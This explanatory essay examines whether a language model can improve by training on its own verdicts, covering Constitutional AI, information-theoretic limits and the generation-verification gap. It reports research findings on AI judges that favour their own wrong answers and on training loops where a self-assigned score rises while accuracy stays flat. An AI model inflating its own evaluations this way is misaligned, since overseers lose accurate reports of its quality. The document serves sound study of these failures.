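# Can a Model Improve by Learning from Its Own Judgment? The Bootstrapping Argument For and Against

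## Training a model on its own verdicts, and the objection that this is circular

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers first train it to predict the next fragment across a very large body of mostly human writing (pretraining). They then adjust it using examples of good and bad answers, or scores for answers, until it follows instructions well. Those scores used to come mainly from people, but since the early 2020s a growing share has come from language models, sometimes from the model being trained or a copy of it.

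People disagree about whether a model can improve by training on its own verdicts. Critics call this circular because a model that does not know the answer to a question cannot mark its own answer correctly either, so it has nothing to learn from its own marks. Defenders reply that a model's first answer is often not its best, that the same model judges better when it has time to search, compare attempts and reconsider, and that training can then teach it those better judgments. The two sides disagree about less than their slogans suggest, which is one reason to set out each argument premise by premise.

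### One round of the loop

A program gets an answer from a model by sampling. It feeds the question to the model, draws one fragment at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer ends. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At 1 the program uses the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most likely fragment. Above 0, the same question yields different answers on different tries, some right and some wrong. A *single pass* is one such answer, with no further search, voting, revision or delegation.

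The same model can also act as a judge. Its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same, but the program now gives it a question, one or more answers, and an instruction to evaluate them. If there are two answers, labelled A and B, the program can read the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next fragment of text and use them as the strength of the preference, without sampling a reply. The judge can also give a mark. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that research a question and write a report, gives a language model the question, the report and a single criterion, asks for a whole number from 0 to 4, and divides it by 4 to get a reward. The simplest verdict is accept or reject. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reserves the word "verifier" for an evaluator with a guarantee of soundness, such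 as a program that checks mathematical proofs. A language model that marks answers counts as a judge because it has no such guarantee, however well it performs.

Call the model the *generator* when it produces answers and the *judge* when it evaluates them. One round of training then goes like this:

1. Sample: the generator produces several answers to each of many questions.
2. Judge: the judge scores the answers or compares them in pairs.
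3. Select: the program keeps the answers that did best, or pairs each better answer with a worse one.
4. Train: an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the preferred answers become more probable and, in some methods, the rejected ones less so.

Step 4 changes the model slightly, and the new version can take both roles in another round, as in the 2024 method Self-Rewarding Language Models. If the judging in step 2 took a lot of extra computation, such as long reasoning or a vote over many attempts, step 4 amounts to *distillation*, which means training a model to give in a single pass the output of a slower procedure built from that model.

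Definitions of a closed loop differ. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the loop run without continuous human supervision, and allows teacher models, verifiers and other outside components. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews the improvements. The circularity objection applies to a stricter kind of *closed loop*, in which the model goes through repeated rounds of answering, judging and training with no outside information about the right answers. A system that writes programs and runs them against a test suite may involve no people, but it isn't closed in this sense because every test result provides information the model did not have.

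### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic, is the founding example of training on machine verdicts. They wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests without any human labels marking which answers were harmful. They started with a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it would assist with nearly anything.

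In the first stage, the model criticised and revised its own answers. Bai and colleagues assembled 182,831 prompts meant to draw harmful responses out of a model. People had written 42,496 of them, and a language model had generated the rest. In one example, the prompt asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The program then asks the model to identify ways in which the response is harmful, unethical or illegal, and the model writes that hacking a network invades the neighbour's privacy and may break the law. A second instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the revised answer advises against hacking the network. The researchers called each pair of instructions a "principle". They wrote 16 of them, rather ad hoc by their own account, and the program picked one at random for each of four successive revisions. They then trained a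 pretrained model on the original prompts and the revised answers, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep it helpful. They left the critiques out of the training data, so the new model learned to give immediately the kind of answer that the old one had reached in several steps.

The critiques at this stage were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked for a rewrite directly, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. So the accuracy of the self-criticism cannot explain most of the improvement in the large models. The improvement more likely came from the revision request, which explicitly stated which way to change the answer.

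The second stage replaced human preferences with the model's. The model from stage one wrote two responses to each prompt. A "feedback model" received both, along with a principle for choosing between them, such as which one "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers recorded the probability it gave each response and used these comparisons to train a preference model, a separate network that scores any response. They then used reinforcement learning to train the stage-one model to write responses that the preference model scored higher. This method is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, after the older reinforcement learning from human feedback.

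The judge was closely related to the generator but not identical to it. Usually it was a pretrained model without the later training, but in a variant where the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it was the helpful model. Once this judge had picked a winner in its written reasoning, the probabilities it gave were nearly 0 or 100 percent, and a generator trained on them drifted towards extreme responses. The researchers got better behaviour by restricting every probability to between 40 and 60 percent.

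Crowdworkers then held conversations with the models and picked the better of two responses, in 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm. This main result made the method famous, but the comparison was not quite even. The crowdworkers were told that when two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer one that engaged with the request over an evasive one. The human-feedback model had learned from older labels, which, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, probably rewarded evasion. Some of its disadvantage may therefore come from the change in instructions, not from machine labels being better. With too much training, the models trained on AI feedback also became harsh or added boilerplate assurances that the user was valued and cared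 for.

The process also relied on outside input. People supplied the starting model's training labels, many of the prompts, worked examples for the judge, 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, and the principles. The experiment showed that a model's verdicts can replace human ones on one dimension of behaviour, but it did not test what happens without any outside input.

AI feedback has since become ordinary practice. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced the short list of principles with a detailed description of the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude. According to Anthropic, Claude uses that document to construct training data for later versions of Claude, including rankings of possible responses. Research on the judges is growing quickly too. Of the papers Chen and colleagues collected, 318 deal with evaluators, and 82 percent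 of those were posted in 2026, though their search method favoured recent work.

### The information objection

The charge of circularity, in its most general form, has four steps:

- I1. In a closed loop, no information about the right answers enters from outside the model.
- I2. A process that receives no such information from outside cannot end up with more of it than it started with.
- I3. A model improves only if it gains information about the right answers.
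- I4. Therefore a closed loop does not improve the model.

I1 is true by definition, so the only question is which real systems it describes. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) lists what would open the loop: fresh human data, feedback from an environment, or a fixed verifier or reference that does not depend on the model's current state. A frozen copy of the starting model is a borderline case because it is fixed and could restore something that later rounds had lost, but it adds nothing that the loop did not begin with.

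I2 has a theorem behind it, the data processing inequality. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply it as follows. Let X stand for the capability that the model is meant to acquire, and Pₜ for the model's weights after round t. The model generates training data from Pₜ plus random noise, and the next weights, Pₜ₊₁, come from Pₜ, those data and more noise. None of the noise has anything to do with X. Write MI(A; B) for the mutual information between two quantities, meaning how much knowledge of one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

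MI(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ MI(Pₜ; X)

whatever the method of generating or training. Random noise and reshuffling can lose what the weights hold about X, but they cannot add to it. Wang and colleagues call this Generative Containment, and they are explicit about the condition: external data or checks against the true answers break the chain, and then the information can grow.

That leaves I3, which matters more than its place in the list suggests. The inequality limits how much information the weights contain about the right answers, but not how often the model produces those answers when asked. To get from "no new information" to "no improvement", the critic has to assume that the model can't produce right answers more often without gaining information about them.

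### Shared errors and self-certification

Two other objections often travel under the name of circularity, and they need separate treatment because they rest on different premises. The *shared-error objection* predicts damage where the information objection predicts a standstill:

- E1. Many of the generator's mistakes come from what its weights encode, and not from unlucky draws in sampling.
- E2. A judge with the same weights evaluates answers by the same encoded content.
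- E3. So the judge tends to approve those mistakes.
- E4. Training makes approved answers more probable.
- E5. Therefore the loop entrenches those mistakes.

None of this depends on the loop being closed. The model also need not get worse overall, since the loop might correct many careless slips while reinforcing a smaller number of settled errors.

Much of the evidence concerns "self-preference", the tendency of a language model to rate its own answers above those of others. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Zheng and colleagues reported the bias in 2023, and Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that it is stronger in models that are better at recognising their own text. This suggests a simple fix, disguising the text. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tested this by altering word choice and other surface cues. Harmful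 self-preference, where a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, decreased but did not disappear, because a judge can still recognise its own answer by the opinion it expresses. Removing the bias completely would require separating the judge's decisions from its beliefs about what is correct, which according to E2 is impossible for a shared set of weights.

A study of medical question answering, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), supports the same conclusion. In one of its tests, all eight judges ranked their own model's answers higher than outside judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer slightly weakened the bias, so a simple preference for their own model's name cannot explain it.

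Still, a model that prefers its own answers does not necessarily approve of its own mistakes, since a model that is better than its rivals should prefer its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that early tests never checked whether the verdicts were correct, and that later ones confuse bias with uncertainty. It proposes a control that replaces the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model and measures how often the judge picks that one. Some of the measured self-preference turns out to come from the judge's uncertainty. This is only partly reassuring for training, because an unsure judge also accepts wrong answers, though it has less reason to accept the same ones every time.

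The most direct support for E3 comes from training. Tan and colleagues found in 2025 that when the reward depends on the model's own confidence, the training loop over-rewards mistakes that the model makes with high confidence. Chen and colleagues, who report this finding in their survey, call this the self-confirming loop.

The *self-certification objection* leaves open whether the model gets better, and asks who could know:

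- C1. To have good reason to believe that the loop improved the model, someone needs evidence that the judge is reliable.
- C2. In a closed loop, the only evidence on offer is more verdicts from the same judge.
- C3. A source's own reports cannot show that the source is reliable.
- C4. Therefore no one who relies on the loop alone has good reason to believe that it improved the model.

Philosophers call the move that C3 forbids *epistemic bootstrapping*. Their stock example is a driver who concludes that a fuel gauge works after consulting only the gauge. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, raise the same objection to software built from language models. In one of their examples, a model acting as analyst claims that a task should have priority, and another model acting as validator replies that the analysis is correct. The program then files the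 reply as evidence and marks the claim "validated", without any observation of the world. They conclude that a better validator would not help, because its output would still be a generated proposition and not an observation.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue from strict definitions, without experiments. They don't count anything a language model generates as an observation, however often it is right. Someone could accept C3 and still think a judge can be trusted once people have compared its verdicts with answers they know from elsewhere. That comparison is evidence from outside the loop, so it avoids C2 without contradicting C3.

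### The argument that the loop can work

The defenders' case also has premises, and it deserves the same treatment:

- B1. A single pass does not use all that the model contains.
- B2. Some procedure built from the same model judges answers better than a single pass does.
- B3. Distillation can transfer at least part of that advantage into the single pass.
- B4. The improved model allows a further round, in which a procedure built from it again judges better than its single pass.
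- B5. Therefore a closed loop can improve a model, and can do so more than once.

The procedure in B2 might be to reason at length in writing, vote over many attempts, revise an answer, or split a hard question into easier ones. Building a more capable system out of many calls to a weaker one is called *amplification*.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) supports B1, although its subtitle says that self-improvement is not near without a different kind of method and it upholds the data processing inequality in full. It grants that a change of representation or a deeper search can give access to consequences "already implicit in fixed data", and that no law of information forbids this. Further support comes from work cited by Chen and colleagues, in which Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a signal in language models' internal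 activity that tracks whether the current attempt is going well and is available before the model has written any critique of it.

Bai and colleagues ran an early test of B2. They showed models of various sizes 438 pairs of responses and asked which response in each pair was more helpful, honest or harmless. Larger models did significantly better when they reasoned in writing before choosing, and averaging the verdicts from five such attempts gave a small further improvement.

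A judge can raise the share of right answers without being very accurate, as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a fraction *p* of the generator's answers to a question is right, and the judge accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. The fraction of accepted answers that is right is then *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). If *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, this is larger than *p* exactly when *a* is larger than *b*. For example, if *p* is one half, a judge that accepts 60 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones raises the share of right answers to 60 percent. The rise in quality from a judge's filtering or reweighting is called the *generation-verification gap*. If the two acceptance rates are reversed, the share falls to 40 percent, which is the situation E3 describes. The defenders and the proponents of the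 shared-error objection therefore disagree about something measurable, namely which questions, and how many, have *a* larger than *b*.

A recent example of B3 is Self-Verified Distillation, a 2026 method by Tony Lee and Percy Liang described in a survey by Chen and colleagues. The model generates candidate solutions to questions without answers, filters them by being prompted to verify them, and trains on what remains. This improved performance in mathematics, science and coding without an outside teacher, tool or answer key. The survey also cites Harsh Patel (2026), who identified a class of procedures that models can carry out step by step but cannot learn by training on examples. A model therefore cannot always learn to reproduce a better judgment in a single pass.

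B4 is the boldest premise. If B1 to B3 are true, they deliver one round of improvement. B4 adds that the advantage reappears after the model has absorbed it. A procedure with nothing more to draw out of the model after the first round would satisfy B1 to B3 but stop improving it.

The arguments conflict less than one might expect. A defender can accept I1 and I2 and reject only I3, arguing that a model can improve by using information it already has. The self-certification objection contradicts none of B1 to B5.

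### Three meanings of "improve"

"Improve" can mean three things here. *Average improvement* means that a typical single attempt gets better. *Wider reach* means that the model can solve problems it previously could not solve even with many attempts. *Warrant* means that someone has good reason to believe the model has improved in one of those two ways.

Researchers measure a model's average performance by its success rate on one try (pass@1) and estimate its reach by pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose that before training, a model solves 50 of a test's 100 problems on 40 percent of its tries, another 10 on 2 percent, and the other 40 never. After training, it solves the first 50 on 90 percent of its tries and the rest never. Its pass@1 has risen from about 20 percent to 45 percent, but with 200 tries at each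 problem, the old model would solve about 60 problems and the new one 50.

Something like this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which pass@1 rose while the diversity of answers and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem fell. They also cite Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that reinforcement learning mainly sharpened lines of reasoning the original model could already sample. The rewards in that training came from checks against correct answers, so even a constant supply of outside information does not guarantee that training will extend what a model can do.

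I3 is hard to believe as a claim about the average, since a model that gave its best available answer more often would score higher without learning anything new. It is more plausible as a claim about reach. The arithmetic above partly supports that reading for a loop that only selects among sampled answers, because when *p* is 0 there is no right answer for a judge to pick. Defenders who want wider reach need a procedure that constructs answers no single pass would produce, and B2 as it stands does not guarantee one.

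Whether a claim of improvement is justified depends on where the measurements come from. For Constitutional AI, they came from crowdworkers outside the training process. Without an outside check, developers are most likely to be reassured by the judge's own average score, but Chen and colleagues describe loops in which that score keeps rising while accuracy stays flat.

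## Whether a closed process can add information

The information objection depends on a theorem, so the first thing to establish is what that theorem limits. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity X, written H(X), is the average number of bits it takes to report its value. If someone learns a second quantity Y and still has an average uncertainty of H(X | Y) about X, the *mutual information* is the amount by which the uncertainty fell:

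MI(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be the right answer to a question, and a model's weights favour the right one 80 percent of the time. The entropy of the right answer, H(X), is then 1 bit. Someone who sees the favoured answer still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the weights hold 0.28 bits of information about the right answer.

### The ceiling

The data processing inequality applies to any three quantities in a chain, X → Y → Z, where Z depends on X only through Y. Its proof is short. There are two ways to add up the information that Y and Z together hold about X, depending on which one comes first:

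MI(X; Y) + MI(X; Z | Y) = MI(X; Z) + MI(X; Y | Z)

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore MI(X; Z) ≤ MI(X; Y).

Wang and colleagues get their result by applying this twice. As before, X is the capability the model is meant to acquire and Pₜ is its weights after round t. Let Qₜ be the training data that the model generates in that round. The chain is

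X → Pₜ → (Pₜ, Qₜ) → Pₜ₊₁

The model generates the data from its weights and sampling noise, so MI(Qₜ; X) ≤ MI(Pₜ; X), and the weights and data together hold no more information about X than the weights alone. Training uses only the weights, the data and more noise, so applying the inequality again gives MI(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ MI(Pₜ, Qₜ; X) = MI(Pₜ; X). Because the first bound holds for any amount of data, a model can't make up for weak knowledge by generating more. In the yes-or-no example, a million self-generated answers together hold at most 0.28 bits of information about the right answer.

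A process is no longer closed if it uses outside data or checks against true answers, and much smaller leaks can also open it. If a researcher runs eight versions of an otherwise closed loop and keeps the one that scores best against an answer key, that choice can add up to three bits of information, since log₂ 8 = 3. Three bits are too few to teach a model thousands of answers, but the process is still not strictly closed.

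### Imitation alone has no direction

A simpler argument reaches a similar conclusion without mutual information. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, considers a model Q whose successor R learns only to imitate Q's output. Training lowers R's average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability R gives to each sample from Q. That average has two parts:

average loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

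Changing R has no effect on H(Q). The other part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far R's probabilities are from Q's. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy of Q, even with unlimited data.

With limited data, the successor does worse. Suppose each round replaces the model's probabilities with the frequencies found in N samples. Diversity, measured as the chance that two independent draws differ, then shrinks on average by a fraction 1/N per round. At 100 samples a round, about 37 percent remains after 100 rounds. An answer missing from one round's sample never comes back. Zenil claims this result only for plain resampling, not for neural network training in general.

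The first version of Zenil's paper went further and claimed to prove that a model must collapse as the share of authentic outside data in its training falls towards zero. The revised version, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, contains a counterexample. Each new model is an exact mixture of its predecessor and a fixed outside source, whose share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The share goes to zero, but only 1/(t + 1) of the original error is left after t rounds, so the error goes to zero too. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The outcome therefore depends on how much correction accumulates over all the rounds, and a shrinking share of outside data can be enough to prevent collapse.

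The correction can come from sources other than text written by people. Zenil's exceptions include the rules of a game, a proof checker, the measured running time of a program, a sensor reading and a failed experiment.

In the disputed loop, a judge selects among the answers before training, so the loop does more than imitate. The training target becomes Q reweighted by the judge's verdicts, and an exact copy of Q is no longer the best successor. Zenil replies that the selection rule has become part of the learning system and must itself be examined, because generating data does not by itself supply "the criterion that turns recursive change into recursive improvement". This is a fair demand, and it shifts the argument to the quality of the judge, which the theorem does not settle.

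### What the ceiling leaves open

A model's weights can contain much more information than a user sees in its answers. Suppose a model correctly answers each of many yes-or-no questions on 60 percent of its tries. A single sampled answer contains only about 0.03 bits of information about the right one. The weights contain a full bit, because the more probable answer is always right. If training made the model always give its more probable answer, accuracy would rise from 60 to 100 percent while the information in the weights stayed at 1 bit per question. The inequality allows this sort of change, which researchers call sharpening. High mutual information doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that gets every yes-or-no question wrong also contains a full bit about each right answer. Anyone who knew it was always wrong could reverse its answers to get the right ones.

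Shannon's measure also leaves out the work needed to extract information. The number 8,051 is 83 × 97. Both factors are prime, and no other pair of primes has the same product, so the number determines its factors and H(factors | 8,051) = 0. By this measure, anyone who has the number already has complete information about the factors and can learn nothing from being told them.

Yet a person who cannot factor 8,051 learns something when she is told that its smaller prime factor is 83. She might already know that it is the product of two primes and that the smaller one must be below 90, because 90² is 8,100. Its digits rule out 2, 3 and 5, which leaves 21 primes. If she has no reason to favour any of them, her uncertainty is log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, and the answer removes all of it.

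She could also have found the factors unaided. Dividing by each prime in turn, starting from 2, would get her to 83 on the 23rd attempt, or she could notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7² and get (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) almost at once. Neither route uses an outside fact, and neither violates the inequality, because the ceiling was already at its maximum. In mathematics, then, premise I2 is true but has no bearing on whether a model can improve. The factors of 8,051 could not have been otherwise, so their entropy is zero, and the inequality of Wang and colleagues becomes 0 ≤ 0 in every round, whether or not the model can factor.

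She does need to know what would count as an answer. A person who could not multiply would not recognise 83 and 97 as the factors even after finding them by chance. Here her own knowledge of multiplication supplies the criterion Zenil asks for.

### The scandal of deduction

Philosophers knew this puzzle long before language models existed. If the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion must be true too. Suppose that the information in a statement consists of the possibilities it rules out. A valid conclusion then rules out only possibilities that the premises already rule out, so nobody who accepts the axioms of arithmetic could learn anything from a theorem derived from them. The logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction" in the early 1970s.

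Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. *Depth information* gives weight only to logically consistent possibilities, and deduction never increases it. *Surface information* also gives weight to possibilities that contain a contradiction not visible at the current depth of analysis. Deduction increases surface information by exposing such contradictions, so the reasoner can discard those possibilities.

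The information objection raises the same problem as the scandal of deduction, with a model's weights in place of the axioms. If mathematicians can learn things by thinking, that is a reason to doubt I3, the claim that a model cannot improve without gaining information about the right answers. The parallel is imperfect because Hintikka was concerned with valid deduction, and a language model's reasoning can contain a false step. It still shows that a reasoner can have something to learn without receiving new information. How much there is to learn depends on what the reasoner can compute, and Hintikka's measure was not designed around a reasoner's time or memory.

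### Information for a reasoner with limited means

Zenil gives an example in which the information a learner gains from the same data depends on how much of it the learner can inspect. One cell in a row of 1,024 contains a 1 and the rest contain 0. The full row fixes the position of the 1, which is 10 bits of information. A learner who may look at only one cell gains about 0.01 bits on average, and one who may look at 512 cells gains an average of 5.5 bits. Zenil defines the *accessible information* for a given budget as the most that any procedure within the budget can extract. It rises with the budget but never exceeds the full mutual information.

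Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a more general definition in 2020, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They start from a family V of predictors, which can be any set of methods that the reasoner is able to run. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise about Y that any predictor in V achieves when it has X, where surprise means the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true value. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest it achieves without X. The *usable information* that X provides about Y is

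I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. If V contains only predictors that cannot do arithmetic, a number such as 8,051 provides very little usable information about its factors. If a program then factors the number and writes the result beside it, the same predictors can read the answer, and the usable information rises to its maximum. Computation can therefore increase usable information, although by the data processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information.

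*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a weakness of this definition is that it can limit the time a predictor takes to run, but not the time needed to find the predictor. For example, a printed table of the factors of every four-digit number lets you look up an answer instantly, but someone had to do all the divisions to compile it.

Their own measure puts a single time limit on both training and use. It also separates patterns that a reasoner can learn from detail that looks random to it. For a source of data X, they consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate samples, within T steps. They pick the program that minimises

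length of P + average of log₂ (1 / P(X))

The first term is the number of bits in the program, and the second is the number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the winning program, the first term is the *epiplexity* of the data (short for "epistemic complexity") and the second is their *time-bounded entropy*. Shuffled pixels have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them much better than a very short one that treats every value as equally likely. Highly repetitive text has little of either quantity. Text with long and intricate dependencies has a lot of epiplexity, because predicting it well takes a long program.

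Both quantities depend on the time limit, and deterministic computation can increase both. For time-bounded entropy, an example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short secret key into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. The string's Shannon entropy can't exceed the length of the key. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), the string has nearly as much entropy as truly random bits. They also prove that its epiplexity stays close to constant, so the computation adds unpredictability but almost nothing to learn. The proof assumes that such generators exist, as cryptographers generally do.

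For learnable structure they turned to *cellular automata*. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row is 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Finzi and colleagues filled rows of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The starting row and the rule completely fix the result, so by Shannon's measure the final row adds nothing. Three rules gave very different results:

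- Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern. The models quickly learned to predict it, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- Rule 30 produces apparent chaos. The models made no progress, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and there was no epiplexity to speak of.
- Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide and interact. The models kept improving slowly as they received more computation, and epiplexity was high.

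Searching over all programs is impossible, so these figures are estimates from neural networks. The easier of two methods adds up how far the model's prediction error is above its final level over the course of training. Finzi and colleagues say this is not rigorous and recommend it only for rough comparisons. The slower method records what a student network has to learn from a teacher network at each step. The easier method usually gives values several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

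A follow-up experiment with rule 54 shows how far the result depends on the observer. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out the intermediate rows first. Above a certain amount of computation, the second approach suddenly worked better and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the models had learned to run the simple rule step by step. Models with too little computation to do this needed a longer list of regularities about shapes and collisions, so the data had that additional structure only for them.

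This result lends considerable support to self-training, because computation without any new observations turned random rows into data from which a model learned something substantial. Finzi and colleagues describe AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, in the same terms, although on Zenil's account the rules of chess are an outside constraint. The cellular automata differ from a closed loop, however, because an ordinary program applied the rule without mistakes. In a closed loop, the language model does the computing, and its wrong steps produce false training data that are just as learnable as correct data.

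### Structure that has no bearing on the task

A critic can accept all these definitions and reply that the dispute was about right answers, not learnable structure. Finzi and colleagues concede that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content", so a model can learn a great deal of structure and be no better at a given task.

In one experiment, they trained models on the same chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first. Shannon's measure assigns the same total information to both orders, but working out the moves from the final position is harder, and that format had higher epiplexity. They then trained the models further on two new chess tasks. The extra structure made the models that had seen the position first significantly more accurate at judging how large an advantage one side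 had, but no better at puzzles that require finding the best move.

The mismatch can be much worse. A model trained on a thousand years of consistent genealogy for an invented kingdom would absorb plenty of structure without learning any history. A closed loop can produce similar material without anyone intending it, if the model's false beliefs fit together well. Usable information is less open to this complaint because it is always information about a particular target Y, but measuring it requires the true values of Y, which a closed loop does not have. Neither measure can therefore show, from inside the loop, that what the model is learning is correct. They show only that the critic cannot use the data processing inequality to conclude that there is nothing useful to learn.

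### Knowledge that is absent

In some cases the objection holds. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes one in *Capability amplification* (2019), an essay first posted in 2016. He imagines that his brain stores a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to each string of bits as if by a separate coin toss. The only way to find out a value of f is to read him the string, one bit per second, and ask.

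Suppose a procedure spends N seconds trying to build a better question-answering system from a weaker one with his help. He can hear at most N bits in that time, so he can supply values only for strings of up to N bits. If the weaker system also depends only on those values, so does the new one, and another round adds no new values. Because the tosses were independent, those values don't help predict the value of a string of N + 1 bits, so the new system will be right half the time, however well it reasons.

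Christiano calls this an *obstruction*, meaning a boundary that no amount of repeated improvement can cross. His procedure gives the system more than a closed loop would, since a person who knows f takes part in every round. A model training alone would have only the values already in its weights. The information objection fully holds for questions about the missing values. The mutual information between what the system has and those values is zero, so even with unlimited computation it can't do better than chance unless somebody tells it the answers.

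How much this matters depends on what f represents. If its values are random bits, Christiano sees no loss, because any other bits would do as well. If they describe what he cares about, he thinks the loss is tolerable, since a system could start with a few basic human preferences and learn the rest from people later. The loss is serious if f contains something a system needs to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without it could lose out to one that has it.

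Mutual information distinguishes the factors of 8,051 from the values of f. If the question and the model's weights together determine the answer, so that an unlimited reasoner could work it out, the knowledge is *hard to extract*, as with the factors. If even an unlimited reasoner would remain uncertain, part of the knowledge is *absent*, as with the values of f. I3 fails for knowledge that is hard to extract but holds for absent knowledge, because without new information a model can do no better than the best guess its evidence allows.

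The computation required can be so large that the distinction makes little practical difference. Nobody has published a way to factor the product of two well-chosen primes of several hundred digits on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. A closed loop would make about as little progress on such a number as on f, even though the number determines its factors. From the outside, even a thousand wrong answers would not show whether the model lacks the knowledge or has not found a way to reach it.

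Facts that a model recalls unreliably raise a further difficulty. If the training text neither states nor implies a person's date of birth, the date is absent in the same way as a value of f. But suppose the text did contain the date, and the model answers correctly for one wording of the question and gives a different date for another. The weights then hold some information about the right answer, and no theorem prevents training from making the model give it more often. For that to happen, however, the judge has to identify the correct date, and it has no check comparable to multiplication.

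## Whether judging an answer is easier than producing it

A model recalling a date of birth or writing a short story has no check comparable to multiplication. A judge can still be useful in training if it is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Whether models can do this with their own answers has to be tested, and the results differ a good deal between arithmetic, trivia and fiction.

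### How good the judge has to be

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly on 40 percent of its tries, and the judge accepts 80 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 32 of the 40 right ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so 64 percent of the accepted answers are right. If the judge instead accepts 50 percent of the right answers and 70 percent of the wrong ones, it accepts 20 right answers and 42 wrong ones. Only about 32 percent of the accepted answers are then right, which is below the generator's original 40 percent, so training on them would make the model worse.

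The generator's odds of being right are 2 to 3, and filtering multiplies them by the ratio of the judge's acceptance rate for right answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. With rates of 80 and 30 percent, the odds become 16 to 9. Since the improvement depends only on this ratio, a judge can reject most right answers and still filter very well. One that accepts 20 percent of right answers and 1 percent of wrong ones raises the share of right answers from 40 to 93 percent. However, the program then discards more than nine answers in ten, and those it keeps may come mostly from questions that are easy to check.

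None of this requires the judge to know the answer. A pupil who can't work out how many buses a school trip needs can still rule out 31.3. The judge doesn't have to be very accurate either. With the same generator, a judge that accepts 60 percent of right answers and 50 percent of wrong ones gets only 54 percent of its verdicts correct, yet it raises the share of right answers from 40 to 44 percent. If a generator is right 90 percent of the time, a judge that accepts everything gets 90 percent of its verdicts correct but leaves the share of right answers unchanged. Comparing a model's accuracy as a judge with its accuracy as a generator can therefore understate or overstate how much its judgments would help.

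### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave a precise definition of the generation-verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of the answers that a generator f gives to a set of questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A judge g marks each answer, and a rule turns the mark into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Multiplying the probability of each answer by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives a reweighted generator f_g. The gap is

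gap(f, g) = J(f_g) − J(f)

In the example above, the gap is 24 percentage points for the good judge and about −8 for the bad one.

A generator that is already right 99 percent of the time can gain at most one point, and its remaining mistakes are probably subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a *relative gap*. If s is the success rate on a question before reweighting and s′ the rate afterwards, the relative gap is the average over all questions of

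(s′ − s) / (1 − s)

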